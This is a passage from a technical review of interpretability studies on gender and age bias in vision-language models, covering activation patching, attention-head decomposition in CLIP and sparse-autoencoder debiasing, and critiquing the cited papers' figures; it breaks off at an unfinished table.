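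Copying groups of tokens is more informative. In a LLaVA-type model, two inputs with the same question but different pictures differ only at the visual tokens, so copying all of these before the language model's first layer recovers 100%. After the last layer, the final token's vector alone determines the next word, so copying that vector also recovers 100%. A researcher can test each group at the layers in between to see where the information about the person leaves the visual tokens and where it reaches the final token.

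Some researchers copy activations from several neighbouring layers at once, which can make a weak effect look sharply localised. When Zhang and Nanda tried windows of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Layers in a window may work together, and copying them jointly also prevents information from the changed run from entering between them. Because the result applies only to the window as a whole, Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first.

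### Copying part of an activation

Researchers who suspect that one direction in activation space encodes gender may copy only the part of the activation along that direction. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, then

patched = changed + (v · original − v · changed) × v

Patching a subspace of activations can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x, which reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

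Suppose the changed input is 1 and the original is 5, and a researcher copies the original run's activation into the changed run only along the direction midway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, because the difference in the first unit activates the second. The patch seems to have found where the network stores its input, even though the third unit, which carries the input to the output, hasn't changed.

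The same thing happened in GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside one MLP layer so that copying the activation along it would change the model's answer. This copying reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although replacing the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. This should have made little difference if the direction really carried the information the model uses to answer, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

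Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, because they may reveal real latent structure in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave that question open and compare the effect of each learned direction with that of the whole activation at the same place. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text-only model, a learned direction in the last activation before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as the whole activation did. This can happen when the rest of the activation pushes the answer back. They trace most of the excess to the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects. Most of it disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation.

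For any learned direction, they recommend first measuring the effect of copying the whole activation, alone or together with another group of tokens in the same layer, and then reporting the direction's effect as a multiple of that. If the direction has an effect but the whole activation has none, they advise against concluding that the network uses that location. They also suggest repeating the test with attention patterns frozen, since learned directions often work by redirecting attention.

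Many gender directions in bias research are differences between two averages, like the one that Marin-Llobet and colleagues subtracted. These directions are less exposed to the problem because no one has trained them to produce a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, excluding one task, such directions produced 88% of the effect of the whole activation. They tested only text models and only copying between runs, so the figure doesn't apply to subtracting a direction from a VLM's visual tokens.

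Setting an activation to a value it rarely takes can produce an effect that does not occur in ordinary runs. This may have happened when Zhao and colleagues replaced whole layers. To check, a researcher can record the activation on many unmodified pictures of men and women. If the activation hardly differs between the two groups, or differs much less than the patch changes it, the patch shows what the component can do but not what it normally does.

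### Whether the location shows where to intervene

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where patching locates a behaviour is the right place to repair it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, and measured how strongly each layer carried a fact with causal tracing. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model state a falsehood, such as that a Spanish university is in Sweden, and measured how well each edit worked.

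The tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 worked well for most facts, including those that tracing had located elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the correct answer from a noisy input. Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

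They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues explain this more specifically, showing that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway even if the edited layer does not store the fact.

The tracing method may have been part of the problem. Hase and colleagues corrupted inputs with noise, restored five layers at a time and measured the effect in probabilities. Zhang and Nanda later advised against all three as a first choice. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by zeroing activations, but zeroing can also push activations outside their normal range. Their experiments don't show whether tracing with matched inputs would predict success better.

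They also edited weights rather than activations, and a bias may not behave like a fact. Still, reducing a bias by steering one layer does not by itself confirm that the bias arises there. Researchers need to apply the same change to other layers, or to randomly chosen heads, and check whether it reduces the bias less.

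## Which modules and layers carry gender bias

Gender bias in the object detector GLIP could arise in its image encoder, its text encoder, or the fusion layers that pass information between image regions and words. Weng and colleagues compared these modules in an early mediation study from 2024 and found that the image mattered more than the text. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found the strongest effects in the language layers of LLaVA and similar models. The two experiments changed different inputs, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict, and some of the 2026 results can't be right as reported.

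### Masking people in GLIP

Weng and colleagues removed gender from the input either by masking the pixels of every person in the image or by replacing "man" or "woman" in the text with "person". Masking lowered their bias score, which adds up the gaps between men's and women's false-detection rates, by 32.57% on COCO and 12.98% on PASCAL-SENTENCE. Neutral wording lowered it by 15.48% and 5.64%.

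Some of the score is due to chance, and changing the input would not remove that part. The same-gender splits suggest that chance accounts for about 0.3 of the original 1.434. If so, masking removed roughly 40% of the rest.

Masking a person also hides their clothes and posture, not just their face, so the detector can no longer mistake part of a coat for a handbag. The score isn't adjusted for the detector's overall error rate, so fewer false detections will tend to lower it even if the detector treats men and women as unequally as before. Masking an equally large patch of background would show how much of the drop comes from covering part of the picture.

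The effect of neutral wording is also hard to interpret, because the paper's example prompt, a list of objects from "teddy_bear" to "skateboard", contains no gender word. If the prompts contained "man" for pictures of men and "woman" for pictures of women, the text alone gave away the person's gender, which could explain the drop. The drop needs another explanation if every prompt contained both words.

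Weng and colleagues tested which module passes on these effects by leaving the input unchanged and replacing the activations of one module's attention heads with those they have when people are masked. They started with the first layer and added later ones one at a time, so their curves show the cumulative effect rather than each layer's contribution. Replacing the activations in all layers of the image encoder produced about 53% of the effect of masking the input. Replacing those in the fusion layers lowered the COCO score by 0.260 with activations from masked images and by 0.189 with activations from neutral wording.

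Weng and colleagues conclude that the image encoder contributes more than the fusion layers, but their COCO figures don't support this. Masking the input lowered the score by 0.467. The image encoder's 53% share of that is about 0.25, slightly less than the 0.260 for the fusion layers. The two amounts also overlap, because information from the image encoder passes through the fusion layers. There is better evidence that images matter more than text, because masking had a larger effect than neutral wording on both datasets, both at the input and in the fusion layers.

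Changing image and text together lowered the score by more than changing either alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Weng and colleagues take this to mean that the image and text biases are in the same direction. The result also suggests that image and text supply some of the same information.

They then tried to reduce the bias at each encoder. For images, a face detector found each face, a classifier predicted its gender, and the software pasted in a stock face of the other gender. They used the average of the encoder's features for the original and altered images as its output. For text, they averaged the features of the prompt with those of a copy with the gender words swapped.

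| Repair | Bias score, COCO | Bias score, PASCAL-SENTENCE | Detection accuracy, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 | 46.6 |
| Image encoder | 1.118 (−22.0%) | 0.694 (−9.0%) | 46.2 |
| Text encoder | 1.322 (−7.8%) | 0.754 (−1.2%) | 46.6 |

The image repair changes only faces, so it gives better evidence than masking does that perceived gender itself affects GLIP's errors. It doesn't show that the attention heads from the mediation test are the right ones to change, because it modifies the encoder's inputs and outputs, not the heads. Weng and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and without them the text repair's change of 0.009 on PASCAL-SENTENCE is too small to interpret.

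### Swapping a gender word in generative models

Zhao and colleagues asked about each image twice, changing only the gender word in a question such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" One version used the gender that annotators had recorded, and the other used the opposite gender. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, plus MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5, mostly on 500 photographs at a time from FACET or COCO.

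To measure a layer's effect, they ran the wrong-gender question and mixed in activations from the correct-gender question:

blended activation = 0.4 × correct-gender run + 0.6 × wrong-gender run

They then divided the resulting change in the answer by the change the word swap had caused. On FACET, the shares were as follows.

| Model | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Vision layers |
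|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 77% | 95% | 96% | 44% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are most sensitive to changes in the language layers. The pattern is less regular in the other models. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the indirect effect's share of the total effect peaks at layer 16, and in InternVL3.5 it reaches only 14%. Some printed shares don't match the effects beside them. For layer 13 of MiniCPM-V 2.6, the printed share is 22.8%, but dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 48%.

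The differences between language layers are weak evidence about where a model stores gender. Zhao and colleagues state that they replaced the activations of every token in a layer. When both prompts are equally long, a full copy recovers the whole effect at any language layer, so a 40% blend would recover 40% of it at every layer if the network were perfectly linear. Departures from 40% therefore reflect how the later layers react to blended activations, plus any measurement error.

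Two robustness checks in the same paper gave a different profile for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with nothing at language layer 0 and about 97% at layer 16. This profile would be expected if the checks replaced only the last token's activation, because information about the gender word takes several layers to reach the end of the prompt. Such a test would be more informative than the main result, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe the checks this way.

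The word swap also mixes bias with accuracy at recognizing gender. If a photograph shows a female nurse, the right answer to a question about a male nurse is "no". A model that always recognized gender correctly would switch from "yes" to "no" on every swap, producing the largest possible effect without any stereotype. A large total effect, like InternVL3.5's, may just mean that the model recognizes gender accurately.

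LLaVA-1.5-7B's gender recognition was far from perfect. It gave "yes" an average probability of 40% for the wrong gender and about 52% for the right one. The second figure assumes that the total effect of −0.1155 is a change in probability. Zhao and colleagues label it a logit difference, but their appendix lists −0.115 for probabilities and −0.890 for logit differences, so the label is probably wrong. They could isolate stereotyping by comparing occupations, for instance by testing whether a model is more likely to answer "yes" to "male" for a female mechanic than for a female nurse.

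### Effects in layers that never receive the question

Zhao and colleagues report that vision layers account for about 23% to 79% of the total effect in the LLaVA-1.5 models, depending on model size and dataset. The effect of every vision layer should be zero, because LLaVA's vision encoder processes the image without the question. Its activations are therefore the same whichever gender word the question contains, and blending two identical activations changes nothing.

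InstructBLIP's effects are a few hundred-thousandths, close to the expected zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its Q-Former, the connector that reads the question along with the image features. But any encoder that runs without the question should have zero effect, whatever connector follows it, so the LLaVA results are the ones that need an explanation.

One table in the paper's appendix gives zero for the first and last vision layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the main results give about −0.04. The accompanying text suggests that the middle vision layers carry the signal, but the results are almost flat across layers, between −0.030 and −0.040 for all 24 layers on FACET and −0.085 for every layer on COCO.

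A constant difference between patched and unpatched runs, unrelated to the layer, would explain such flat results. It could perhaps come from how the software generates or scores the answers. The appendix test with logit differences also fits this explanation, since all vision layers scored about −2.51 and the sampled language layers between −2.58 and −3.00, although the total effect was only −0.89.

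If the language results include the same constant, they are also too high. Subtracting the vision figure from the figure for language layer 31 in LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces that layer's share of the effect from 65% to about 31% on FACET and from 28% to about 4% on COCO. This correction is speculative, and the vision effect remains unexplained. A simple test would be to overwrite a vision layer's activation with an exact copy of itself. Any change in the model's answer would then come from an error in the procedure.

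The same doubt applies to some of the evidence that layer results depend on the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked InstructBLIP-7B about skin and hair without naming an occupation, the vision layers had effects of about −0.27, more than six times the total effect of −0.04. They conclude that the Q-Former's pattern "inverts" with the prompt. But InstructBLIP's vision encoder doesn't receive this prompt either, so the vision layers' effects should also be zero.

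Their results for language layers have this problem to a lesser degree, but they also vary with the prompt. Layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for 90% of the effect when the prompt named a gender and an occupation, but 45% when it named a gender and a skin tone. A ranking of layers from one question may therefore not hold for another.

### The near-zero natural effect

Zhao and colleagues claim that a model can represent gender without using it. They base this on estimates of the natural indirect effect, which they made without replacing any activations. They reduced the last token's activation at each layer to one number, its position along the direction in which activations varied most, and checked whether this number changed with the gender word and predicted the answer. Three statistical methods gave estimates close to zero at every layer.

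The claim doesn't follow for the language layers. The gender word changed LLaVA's answers, and in a network that computes one layer after another, any effect of the word on the answer has to pass through every language layer. If the total effect isn't zero, the natural effect of a whole layer can't be zero either.

The near-zero estimates show that the chosen number does not capture the signal. Its distribution was practically identical for the two versions of the question. The direction of greatest variation probably reflects differences between photographs or occupations, which are much larger than the effect of one word. A direction that separates the two prompts, such as the difference between their average activations, would suit this test better.

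### Whether sensitive layers are good places to intervene

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their layer results help to reduce bias, a step many localisation studies skip. They chose three language layers and three vision layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and weakened the MLP in one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9. They then measured how much their bias score on 1,000 FACET photographs changed from its starting value of 0.326.

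| Layer | Indirect effect | Change in bias score (weights × 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | −0.038 | +0.043 |
| Language 16 | −0.069 | +0.003 |
| Language 31 | −0.076 | +0.182 |
| Vision 0 | −0.039 | +0.183 |
| Vision 15 | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Vision 23 | −0.040 | +0.161 |

Layer 16 had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it even to half strength moved the score by only 0.010. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between indirect effect and score change, and conclude that sensitivity to replacement does not identify good targets. But the table's six rows give a correlation of about 0.18. Because the indirect effects are negative, a positive correlation means that the more sensitive layers changed the score slightly less. With only six layers, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

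It is also unclear whether the score got better or worse. Zhao and colleagues define it as the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so an increase should mean more errors, yet they count an increase as a reduction in bias. They also warn that damage to the vision layers could inflate the score by making the model answer "no" by default, but by their own definition more "no" answers would lower it.

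Their broader warning about damage is sound. A model that can no longer process the photograph well may tend to answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, and either would change this score without making the model fairer. The researchers did not measure accuracy after weakening the layers, so they can't distinguish this damage from a reduction in bias.

The last vision layer's result was +0.161 at every strength they tried. They suggest that the change to the weights may not have reached this layer, but then the score should not have moved. Something other than the intervention may have shifted the vision results, as in the replacement experiment.

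The test therefore doesn't support choosing targets by their indirect effect, but it is too small and unclear to rule the approach out. Its result is consistent with the experiments on facts in GPT-J, where tracing barely helped predict which layer to edit.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Weng and colleagues attribute gender bias to the image and Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the language layers, but each study could only find effects of what it changed. Masking people in the picture changes the information that enters through the image encoder. Swapping a word in the question changes only what enters LLaVA through the language model, so a correct measurement can't find any effect in the image encoder. Zhao and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show how much bias the image encoder contributes.

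A stereotype that begins in LLaVA's vision encoder also passes through the language layers, because the language model processes the visual tokens together with the words. Replacing a whole language layer would restore the effect of that stereotype just as it restores the effect of a word, so a large effect there doesn't mean that the bias comes from language.

The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measurements. GLIP detects objects, while LLaVA answers questions using a language model trained on a huge amount of text. Weng and colleagues measured a gap between two groups of photographs, while Zhao and colleagues measured how a model's answer about one photograph depends on a word.

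A fair comparison would use one generative VLM and one bias score. Researchers could first change only the face and ask a neutral question, then change only the gender word. In both cases, they would copy activations at selected tokens, such as the visual tokens or the last token, rather than across the whole layer.

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the same university as the word-swap study, provides a weaker kind of comparison. It attributes gender errors to the language model's prior associations. It also tests Weng and colleagues' method on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra, another generative VLM. The bias score got worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For LLaVA on FACET, it fell from 0.927 to 0.737, where 1 is best.

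This is weak evidence that image-side repairs fail in generative models. The score appears to rise when a model names the annotated gender correctly, and a method designed to blur gender should make that harder. The paper also describes Weng and colleagues' method as amplifying image signals, which the GLIP repair does not do, so it is unclear exactly what was tested.

### Retraining one encoder at a time

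In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) looked for the more biased module by retraining one encoder at a time, instead of replacing activations. They used examples that contradict gender stereotypes, kept the rest of the model fixed, and took the main source of bias to be the encoder whose retraining reduced it most. They tested CLIP and PaliGemma2, a generative VLM, on VisoGender, and compared how accurately each model assigned gender to men and to women. The results below are for pictures with two people.

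| Retrained part | CLIP gap (points) | CLIP accuracy | PaliGemma2 gap (points) | PaliGemma2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 56% | 45 | 68% |
| Text | 17 | 57% | 7 | 75% |
| Vision | 8 | 58% | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 7 | 63% | 10 | 81% |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP's vision encoder is more biased than its text encoder, and that the reverse is true for PaliGemma2. CLIP's starting gap between men and women may be smaller than the one in their table, since the reported accuracies, 41% for men and 65% for women, are only 24 points apart. CLIP's vision encoder would still be the more biased of the two.

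A model with a small gap can also be inaccurate. On pictures of one person, retraining PaliGemma2's vision encoder cut the gap from 33 points to 3, but average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the same pictures, retraining the text side cut the gap to 1 point and raised accuracy to 99%. With a second training method, which used a third of the data, retraining the vision encoder still worked better in CLIP. On pictures of two people, however, retraining the vision encoder with this method left the gap almost unchanged at 29 points, and retraining the text side increased it to 37.

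The module whose retraining best removes a bias need not be the source of that bias. PaliGemma2's text side has 2.5 billion parameters and its vision encoder has 0.5 billion, and Kavuri and colleagues suggest that this difference makes retraining the text side more effective. A large language model could learn to compensate for a skew in the visual tokens. The researchers trained the model on celebrity portraits, which they sorted into stereotypical and anti-stereotypical by traits such as beards, glasses and smiles. Any improvement on occupations is therefore indirect, and some of it could come from practice at recognizing gender.

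Taken at face value, the CLIP result agrees with the GLIP study, and the PaliGemma2 result suggests that the language side matters more in at least one generative model. One model of each kind is not enough to establish this difference, but it would be plausible, since a generative VLM's language model does far more of the processing than a text encoder does.

### Changes in the last layers

Two studies followed gender bias through the layers of generative VLMs by reading activations without replacing them. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested pictures of faceless workers, the female lean for florists and hairdressers collapsed near the output and in several cases became male. For nurses and make-up artists, the female lean peaked at 70 to 80% of the network's depth and then only weakened. The male lean for firefighters and construction workers lasted to the end and often grew. The pattern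 was milder in LLaVA, where the female lean shrank toward zero without reversing.

A weaker form of the same late collapse appeared in Qwen2-VL-7B before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. So pretraining seems to create the pattern, and later training seems to strengthen it.

Details in the image affect this signal. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues recoloured one item of clothing, a pink hat cut the male lean for construction workers by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue ones. They conclude that the gender associations originate in the vision encoder, partly because the female lean grows in layers closer to the output when the model receives only the occupation word.

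That contrast shows that images and words lead to different patterns, but not that the vision encoder causes the collapse. The female lean fades inside the language model, whose last layers may treat visual tokens differently from words. To help separate these explanations, researchers could copy the encoder's output from a picture of a visibly female nurse into a run with a picture of a faceless nurse, then follow the signal through the later layers.

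Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, found a change in the late layers on a different task. They asked models which gender would do a better job in a given occupation, offered options such as "male", "female" and "both", and counted an answer as fair if it treated the genders equally. They then examined the answers that each of the last ten layers would give. In LLaVA and Qwen models, the share of fair answers fluctuated across these layers and peaked before the last one, where it dropped suddenly.

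The drop also occurred when the models received no image, so it can't come from the vision encoder alone. It may partly be an artefact of reading answers from earlier layers. A model learns to turn only its last layer's activations into words, so the earlier readings are estimates of what it might have answered. The sudden drop is the difference between estimates from a few layers earlier and the model's real answer.

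## Finding the attention heads and features that carry demographic information

Even after researchers trace gender bias to a layer, many attention heads could carry it. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used version of CLIP, has 24 layers in its image encoder and 16 attention heads in each, or 384 heads. Researchers can directly measure what each head adds to CLIP's output because that output is a sum that includes each head's contribution.

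### Splitting an image vector into heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out this sum. CLIP's image encoder collects information about the picture in one extra token, the class token. After the last layer, a matrix P maps that token's vector into the space that images and texts share. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so

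image vector = P · start + Σ P · attention(l) + Σ P · MLP(l)

where the sums run over the layers l. A layer's attention output is itself a sum over its heads. Head h in layer l contributes

c(l, h) = Σ over tokens i of αᵢ × P · W · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer, αᵢ is the weight the head gives to that token, and W is a matrix the head learned in training.

Because c(l, h) lies in the same space as the text vectors, its dot product with the vector for "nurse" is the head's contribution to the picture's "nurse" score, up to a scaling factor. If a head contributes 0.03 to "nurse" and 0.01 to "doctor", it raises the picture's "nurse" score by 0.02 more than its "doctor" score.

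These are direct contributions only, so if an early head passes gender information to a later one, that information is counted as the later head's contribution. To see which contributions matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLP layers with their averages over a dataset. ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also made little difference, so they concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers.

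### Labelling heads with text

The labelling algorithm TextSpan starts from about 3,500 sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "An image with dogs". It takes the dot product of each sentence's embedding with a head's output for many pictures, and picks as a label the sentence whose scores vary most between pictures. It then removes that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and the remaining embeddings, and repeats. The labels therefore describe how a head's output differs between pictures.

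The top labels of head 1 in layer 22 (L22H1) were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". For L21H2, they were "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", followed by labels about children and dogs. Many heads had no coherent theme, and TextSpan can only find a theme that some sentence in its pool describes.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. When they replaced the output of each head whose label described places with that head's average output, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. But ablating the best of five random sets of ten heads also raised it, to 57.7%, so an improvement after ablation is weak evidence unless the researcher also tries random heads.

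### Searching for gender heads

Yasser and colleagues used this decomposition to look for demographic bias in ViT-L/14, with FACET's photographs of 42 occupations. Their search for gender heads had five steps:

1. Encode five phrases for each concept with CLIP's text encoder and average the vectors. The phrases for "female" were "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She".
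2. For each head and occupation, average the head's output over all photographs of that occupation.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between this average and the directions for the occupation and for "male", "female" and "non-binary". Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
4. Keep the head if, for at least one occupation, its strongest gender similarity exceeds the second strongest by more than one threshold and its occupation similarity exceeds another.
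5. Replace the outputs of all the heads kept with their averages over the whole dataset, and classify the photographs again.

Step 2 pools pictures of men and women, so a head could rank highly because its output always resembles "woman", whoever is in the picture. Mean ablation of such a head would change little, since it removes only what varies between pictures. The ranking is therefore only a list of candidates to test in step 5.

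As a second check, they added 42 occupation texts and six demographic texts to TextSpan's pool and looked for gender texts among each head's top 20. The top 20 for L23H4, a head in the final layer, included "A photo of a woman" and "Gender male".

They also repeated the ablation ten times with random heads from the same layers. Random heads from the whole network would have been too easy a comparison, because most early heads have almost no direct effect. The bias score below is Cramér's V, averaged over the occupations with a significant gender difference.

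| Heads averaged out | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads (mean of ten draws) | 64.16% | 0.381 |

So the selected heads do affect gender bias, and random ones don't. But the reduction is only 5% of the original score.

### Doctors, craftsmen and nurses

The effect is much larger for doctors, whom CLIP often labels as nurses, especially if they are women.

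| Heads averaged out | V | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 36.7% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 36.7% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% |

Removing L23H4 alone achieves 87% of the reduction that removing all four heads achieves, and it nearly doubles accuracy on female doctors. The heads partly duplicate each other, since their separate reductions add up to more than the joint one, so the 87% isn't a true share of the total. With all four removed, CLIP still labels more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

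L21H2 has the clearest gender labels of any head in the original TextSpan results, but mean-ablating it corrected the classification of only about one of the 179 female doctors. This ablation changes only a head's direct contribution, so L21H2 may still matter indirectly, for instance by supplying gender information to L23H4.

For craftsmen, ablation reversed the gap. Accuracy on women rose from 31.6% to 41.1%, while accuracy on men fell from 41.5% to 38.6%.

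Accuracy fell most for nurses, by 5.4 percentage points. Before ablation, CLIP recognized 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male nurses. The heads apparently make CLIP more likely to label women as nurses whatever their job, which causes errors on female doctors but helps it recognize female nurses, and mean ablation removes both effects. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 gained accuracy and seven lost some. Yasser and colleagues present mean ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than repair it, because it can shift errors from one group to another.

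### Thresholds tuned on the test score

Yasser and colleagues set the two thresholds in step 4 by trying 2,400 combinations. They ablated the resulting heads for each one and kept the combination with the lowest V, as long as accuracy didn't fall. They ran this search on the same photographs and with the same score as the final test, and they acknowledge the risk of circularity.

Their random control only partly answers it, because it compares the best of many candidate sets with the average of ten random ones. The random sets' V had a standard deviation of 0.002, so if such scores are normally distributed, the best of 2,400 random sets would be about 0.007 below the average. The selected heads were 0.019 below the average, so the search is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The small gain in accuracy is less certain, because the search excluded every combination that lowered accuracy.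 Choosing thresholds on half of the photographs and testing on the other half would settle the matter.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for L23H4 in *Debiasing CLIP*, where they found the same head with a different method and different pictures. They published their search ten months before Yasser and colleagues, who describe their own as the first for this kind of encoder. Yeo and colleagues used generated pictures from GenderBias-VL and focused on the occupations where CLIP's accuracy differed most between men and women. They treated heads that dominated wrong answers more often than right ones as candidate gender heads, and heads with the opposite pattern as ones that recognize occupations. In ViT-L/14, the top gender head was L23H4.

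Averaging out the gender heads cut the accuracy gap between men and women in the ten worst occupations from 54.7 to 43.7 points. Yeo and colleagues also strengthened the occupation heads. They asked GPT-4o for visual differences between two jobs, turned each difference into a direction with CLIP's text encoder, and amplified the heads' output along those directions. With both steps, the gap fell to 18.0 points.

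Applying the same two steps to random heads cut the gap for these ten occupations to 35.3, a larger reduction than ablating the actual gender heads produced. Part of this is probably regression to the mean. The ten occupations had the largest gaps in the unmodified model, with only about 17 test pictures per gender, so almost any disturbance would tend to shrink them. Over all occupations, the random-head version raised the average gap from 12.9 to 14.6 points, while ablating the gender heads lowered it to 10.7.

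### Age bias and a head with two roles

The search worked much less well for age. Only seven of the 42 occupations showed a significant age difference to begin with. Yasser and colleagues selected three heads, and averaging them out lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, while averaging out random heads gave 0.226.

Guards had the largest age gap. CLIP recognized 89.3% of the young guards but 44.8% of the older ones, of whom there were only 29. Ablation left the figure for older guards unchanged and raised V from 0.238 to 0.247. Age information may be spread over many heads, or phrases such as "Youth" and "Elder" may be a poor way to find the heads that carry it. Yasser and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

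L23H4 was also one of the three age heads. It was the main reason that ablating those heads lowered *gender* bias by 0.015, nearly as much as ablating the four gender heads did. Ablating L23H4 alone made the age gap for guards worse. Ablating a head that carries several attributes is imprecise, because replacing its output with an average removes all of them at once.

### Splitting an activation into features

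A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides an activation more finely. It expands the activation v into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild v from that list:

features = ReLU(W₁ · (v − b₁))

v̂ = W₂ · features + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ to minimise

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ × Σ |feature|

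The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction v̂, and the second penalises active features. This is meant to make each feature represent one recognisable thing, such as a beard.

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a debiasing method called DeBiasLens on this idea. They attached an SAE to the last layer of a VLM's image or text encoder, with up to eight times as many features as the activation has entries. Their loss also rewards accurate reconstruction from smaller subsets of the features and makes use of features that would otherwise never activate. For images, they trained the SAE on 86,744 face photographs from the FairFace dataset, without using demographic labels.

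They needed the labels afterwards to pick out features. A feature counts as active for a group if its activation is above zero in at least 90% of the group's pictures, and as specific to that group if it is active for no other group. For each group, they took the specific feature with the highest average activation. This rule is loose, since a feature active in 91% of pictures of women and 89% of pictures of men would qualify as female, while one active in 80% of pictures of women and none of men would not.

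To debias the model, they set the chosen features to zero, rebuilt the activation, and mixed the result with the original:

new activation = α × v̂ + (1 − α) × v

They usually set α to 0.6, so 40% of the original activation, including its gender information, stays in place.

### Retrieval with CLIP

An and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 to rank FairFace photographs against neutral descriptions. They measured Max Skew for gender among the top 1,000 photographs and multiplied it by 100. A score of 21.9 means that one gender fills about 62% of those places. They compared DeBiasLens with other methods, including Bend-VLM, which adjusts each query's embedding separately, and SANER, which trains a small network to remove gender from neutral descriptions.

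| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | not tested |
| DeBiasLens, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| DeBiasLens, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| DeBiasLens, both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |

When applied to the text encoder, DeBiasLens had the lowest skew for adjectives and stereotypes, but Bend-VLM and SANER did better on occupations and activities. In a larger CLIP model, the order of the encoders reversed, with the image version doing better than the text version on all four kinds of description. The text version also raised the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.9.

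### Does switching off the gender features matter?

The pictures that most strongly activate a gender feature nearly all show one gender, so the feature responds to gender. It also contributes to bias if switching it off reduces the skew more than switching off a random feature does. An and colleagues ran this comparison on the image encoder.

| Skew measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
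|---|---|---|---|---|
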